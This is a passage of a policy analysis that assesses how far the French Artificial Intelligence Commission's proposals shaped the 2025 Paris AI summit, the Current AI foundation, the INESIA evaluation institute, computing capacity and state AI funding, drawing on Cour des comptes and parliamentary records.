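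No such organisation came out of the summit. In November 2025, the Cour des comptes, which audits French public spending, reviewed the summit's results in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. It lists a general declaration, a statement on international governance by the French and Indian co-chairs, and several charters and coalitions on particular subjects. It doesn't list the Commission's "1% AI" scheme, under which large investors in computing power would have reserved 1% of that power for developing countries.

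Other bodies took on the task of assessing knowledge. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley Park, before the Commission reported, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Both followed from the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the court notes that French diplomats were very active in the UN work that led to the compact. Setting binding standards was the most ambitious part of the Commission's idea, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can do that.

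### The declaration and the two refusals

About sixty countries, including China and India, adopted the summit's declaration, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. They called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and compatible with climate goals. The United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit. He said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

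The deputy Laetitia Saint-Paul offered an explanation when the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, appeared before her committee in March 2025. She thought that the United States wanted to keep its lead at any price and that Britain wanted room to catch up, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Chappaz replied that Britain had been closely involved in preparing the summit and that France still hoped to win it over.

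If their stated reasons are the real ones, Britain and the United States had nearly opposite complaints. A tougher text on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but would have made an American signature even less likely. The refusals also suggest that a treaty with binding standards had very little chance in February 2025, no matter what France had done to prepare one.

### Two readings of the summit

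Bouverot wanted the summit to make AI concrete by showing people how it was being used in health, industry, education and climate work. She argued that understanding and trying the technology would show them that it was a tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than science fiction. She also wanted the summit to address AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and to raise the profile of France and Europe in AI.

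Chappaz added that France had invited countries from around the world, including those with no AI companies. This is a good argument, because a worker whose job changes or a country that supplies cheap labour for labelling data has an interest in AI policy even if no local laboratory ever trains a frontier model.

As part of the summit's environmental work, France and two UN agencies started a coalition for sustainable AI with about a hundred participants. The Commission's members had regretted doing too little on the environment, so the summit went further than the report on this subject.

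Many safety researchers thought severe risks had received far too little attention. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said the summit had missed the chance to take them seriously, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a missed opportunity. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, had recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies had promised to publish their plans for managing such risks before the Paris meeting. The Paris signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' promises, but didn't strengthen them.

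The safety researchers have the stronger argument. The Commission itself had counted dozens of existing places to discuss AI's other effects, while these summits were the only regular occasion for heads of government to discuss catastrophic risk. The organisers did include trustworthy AI among their five themes, but they could have widened the agenda and still asked the companies to account for what they had promised in Seoul.

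Google's view was closer to the organisers', at least as presented by Benoît Tabaka, who directs public policy at Google France. At the Assemblée nationale hearing, where he appeared alongside Bouverot, he named infrastructure, talent, and skills and adoption as the company's three priorities for the summit. He said developers needed land, energy and chips for data centres, and French companies urgently needed to start using AI. One would expect these priorities from a company that sells cloud computing and AI services. His opening statement didn't mention severe risks.

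Tabaka spoke for Google, and his remarks cannot be credited to Barral. It is unclear whether she spoke at the summit or at any of the roughly 100 events held around it in Paris that week.

### The public-interest fund

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission proposed an International Fund for Public Interest AI with about €500 million a year. It would pay for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovation in fields such as health and the environment. The Commission wanted to keep the fund separate from the World AI Organization, because a body that both sets rules and distributes money may have conflicts of interest.

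This proposal came much closer to being adopted. At the summit, governments, companies and philanthropists launched Current AI, a foundation that supports open data and open-source tools. The chair of the February hearing said its planned budget was €2.5 billion over five years, or €500 million a year. But Chappaz said it was starting with €400 million in total, less than the Commission had wanted for the first year.

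Martin Tisné also links the Commission to the summit. He was a member of the Commission, led the summit's work on public-interest AI, and went on to chair Current AI. He had worked on open data and public-interest technology for years, so he may have had the idea before the Commission did. But the report gave it official backing and a proposed budget, and the match between the two budgets is unlikely to be a coincidence.

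In November 2025, the Cour des comptes still listed Current AI among the summit commitments that France needed to put into practice.

### Evaluation and INESIA

The Commission wanted a network of public and private bodies able to test AI systems, rather than one French "AI Safety Office" to enforce the whole AI Act.

In January 2025, the government announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA). It brings together four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. INESIA isn't a new legal entity, and the general secretariat for defence and national security runs it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise department.

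This fits the Commission's preference for building on existing expertise, but the earlier summits probably had more influence on INESIA. The United Kingdom and the United States had announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley meeting, and governments agreed in Seoul to link such institutes in a network, so France needed a body of its own to take part.

INESIA's planned budget was €36 million, more than twice the €15 million over five years that the Commission had proposed for evaluation. But the court found that by 30 June 2025 the state hadn't committed any of the money or chosen an organisation to manage it. The four organisations could still do some work with their own staff and budgets, but it was a slow start for an institute meant to keep up with models that change every few months.

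### Computing power

The Commission's target for computing power came from a simple calculation. By 2026, it wanted France to be able to support five companies training the next generation of general-purpose models, 50 adapting models to particular fields, and 1,000 using AI in their operations. It measured their needs in H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip:

| Type of company | Number | Chips each | Total |
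|---|---|---|---|
| Training general-purpose models | 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Adapting models | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Using models | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

The total of 30,000 chips would draw about 21 megawatts. The first row is the weakest part of the estimate. The Commission started from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and assumed the next generation would need about ten times as much computing power to train. It allowed 1,000 chips for that and another 1,000 for running the model. Meta trained its largest model of 2024 on about 16,000 H100s, so the target for all of France would not quite have covered two such projects at once. The Commission did warn that its figures were short-term and left out the needs of a digital giant.

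At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, mostly for data centres. One of the projects, a campus planned by the public investment bank Bpifrance with an Emirati fund and two AI companies, is meant to reach 1.4 gigawatts, more than sixty times the Commission's target. Even if only a modest part of these plans is built, capacity will far exceed that target.

Little of this was due to the report. Investors were planning enormous data centres in many countries, and France had plenty of low-carbon electricity from its nuclear plants. The Commission had advised the state to help such projects with procedures and grid connections, and in February 2025 the government offered 35 sites for data centres. That may well have helped, though officials had been courting foreign investors for years.

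The report had even less to do with the growth in public computing power. In June 2023, three months before the Commission existed, the state announced an extension of Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, which has since raised its capacity from 37 to 126 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). Demand for the enlarged machine is still more than five times what it can supply, according to the Cour des comptes. A much larger public machine, Alice Recoque, is due by the end of 2026, and plans for it also predate the report.

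### The €10 billion fund and the state's budget

The Commission wanted a "France & AI" fund by the end of 2024, with €7 billion from companies and €3 billion from the state. It also suggested changing the taxation of life insurance, a popular form of saving in France, to steer more household money towards innovation. The court reports that the state adopted neither proposal. Instead, Bpifrance is to put €10 billion into AI by 2029. The total is the same, but the money comes through a public bank rather than mostly from companies, and over a longer period.

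The rest of the plan fared much worse. The Commission had asked for about €5 billion a year. The court found that in 2023–2025 the state committed an average of €280 million a year to its national AI strategy, against the €520 million it had first planned. The funding announced for the strategy's third phase, which began in February 2025, was well below even that. These figures aren't fully comparable, since the Commission's plan also covered areas such as health data and digital public services, and the court's figures exclude Bpifrance's investments. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

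The gap between the Commission's proposals and French policy is clearest for chips. The Commission's most expensive proposal was an ambitious €7.7 billion for a European AI chip industry. The measures the court describes for the third phase include €25 million for new chips and related software. France also supports electronics through other programmes, but the state clearly didn't take up the proposal at anything like that scale.

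Official totals can make the effort look larger than it is. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the interministerial committee on AI said that more than €2.5 billion had been "invested" since 2018. The court counts €1.3 billion for the first phase and €1.1 billion programmed for the second, but only 35% of the second-phase money had been spent by June 2025.

France had also not carried out the proposal to end some prior authorisations for health data. The court notes that the country still required authorisation for health research.

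### What the report changed

The summit's agenda is the best evidence that the report had some influence. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had suggested that the summit work on AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, safe systems, and world governance. The summit's five themes were the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and world governance. Since Bouverot was in charge of the summit, the report probably had some influence on these themes.

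France's general attitude to AI predated the report. The Commission itself wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, held four months before the report came out, and that France had argued there for giving more weight to AI's benefits. A French summit would probably have had a broad agenda without the report, though perhaps not in terms so similar to the report's.

The Commission's smaller proposal for "AI cafés", where members of the public could try the technology and discuss it, is easier to trace. The national digital council, co-chaired at the time by Commission member Gilles Babinet, took up the idea, and a year later Chappaz promoted the cafés at an Assemblée nationale hearing. She also presented nine centres for AI research and training, with €360 million in funding, but these were already under way when the Commission reported.

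Carrying out the larger plans requires someone to coordinate the ministries. In November 2025, the court recommended replacing the national AI coordinator with a general secretariat under the prime minister, with authority over the budget. In a parliamentary question of 14 July 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Antoine Valentin complained that there had been no coordinator between July 2025 and March 2026. He cites the court's report for this, but it came out too early to support the second date, which needs another source. If he is right, the government filled the old post instead of creating the stronger office the court wanted.

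Valentin also mentions €655 million in new AI funding, announced in June 2026 through the state's investment programme France 2030, and a plan to give all public employees an AI assistant by the end of the year. The funding adds substantially to the national strategy, but even if the state spent it all in one year, it would cover only about an eighth of the annual amount the Commission wanted.
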